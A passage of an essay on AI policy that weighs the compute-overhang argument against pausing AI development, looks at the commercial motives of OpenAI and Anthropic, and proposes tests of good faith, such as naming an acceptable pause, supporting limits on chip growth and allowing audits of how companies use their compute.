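OpenAI's interest in speed doesn't make the overhang argument false. Sandberg described the basic problem five years before OpenAI existed, and Grace had heard related arguments from people worried about extinction. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post that sets out the argument in detail, acknowledges a gap in it. Even if short timelines lead to a slower takeoff, and a slower takeoff is safer, short timelines may not be the safest choice, because the benefits of more time beforehand might be greater.

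A company's interest affects how far its word can be trusted. If OpenAI would have published the argument whether or not it was sound, publication is no evidence that the argument is sound. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander compares the 2023 statement to an imagined one from ExxonMobil, promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Readers might welcome such a promise and still wonder whether the company would keep it.

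Chip purchases don't prove bad faith either, because OpenAI has customers to serve. Altman complained on the podcast that people keep scarce memory chips in their own computers and use them 5 percent of the time, when data centres could keep them in use. A company could move many of the chips that serve its customers to AI research, so they still add to what it could do in a takeoff even though they aren't idle now.

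Customer demand is also a better explanation for buying chips than for wanting the world to make far more of them. When chips are scarce, OpenAI's purchases mostly leave fewer for other buyers. The $7 trillion plan and the robot-built factories were meant to increase the total supply. Altman hasn't always pushed for more production, though. According to Fakti.bg, he has warned chipmakers that several of them may be counting on the same orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that data centres can't expand without limit.

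Altman may also have changed his mind, or his support for pacing may be consistent with his 2023 plan, which was to go fast early and slow down at critical junctures. He could say that 2026 is such a juncture, and OpenAI took on some of the burden of pacing when it stopped its most capable training for 11 days. The pursuit of cheap compute is harder to reconcile with that plan. In the passages of his September statement that newspapers quoted, he doesn't mention an overhang or explain why it no longer worries him.

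Calls for caution can also be suspected of having commercial motives. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Rules that slow the whole industry could protect a company that is already near the front. That is a reason to examine his proposals closely, but it doesn't make them wrong.

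### Tests of good faith

Someone who opposes a pause only because of the overhang should be able to name a pause they would accept. If compute doubles every six months, developers will have only 1.4 times as much after a three-month pause as they had at the start, and raising a compute cap in stages avoids a single large jump. Belrose comes close to naming such a pause by supporting rules that take effect when a model shows dangerous capabilities. Someone who rejects every pause, even a short one that ends gradually, must have another reason, such as competition with China, and should defend that reason.

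They should also say how large a jump they expect and state the assumptions behind it: the length of the pause, the growth in unused compute during it, the share of new methods that developers couldn't use until it ended, and the time developers would then need to catch up. Gan's model does this, and anyone who doubts its conclusions can change the inputs. Supporters of a pause should likewise say how it would end, since without a plan for ending it, the size of the jump is left to chance.

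Support for limits on chip growth is a more demanding test, because limits would require AI companies to give something up. Davidson passes it by proposing to ban new data centres and chip factories. Amodei supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but these restrictions are meant to preserve the American lead and don't limit Anthropic's own large purchases of computing. People can have honest reasons to oppose limits, such as the value of existing AI to its users, but they then need to explain what would prevent the extra chips from being used for a sudden burst of research.

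Outsiders could check some of those explanations. The AI Futures Project wants auditors with extensive access to verify how companies divide their compute. It also wants the government to measure frontier capabilities and adjust the required shares accordingly. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do part of this work. If OpenAI says it is buying chips for its customers, it could publish the share of compute that serves them and accept a limit on how quickly it can move those chips to research.
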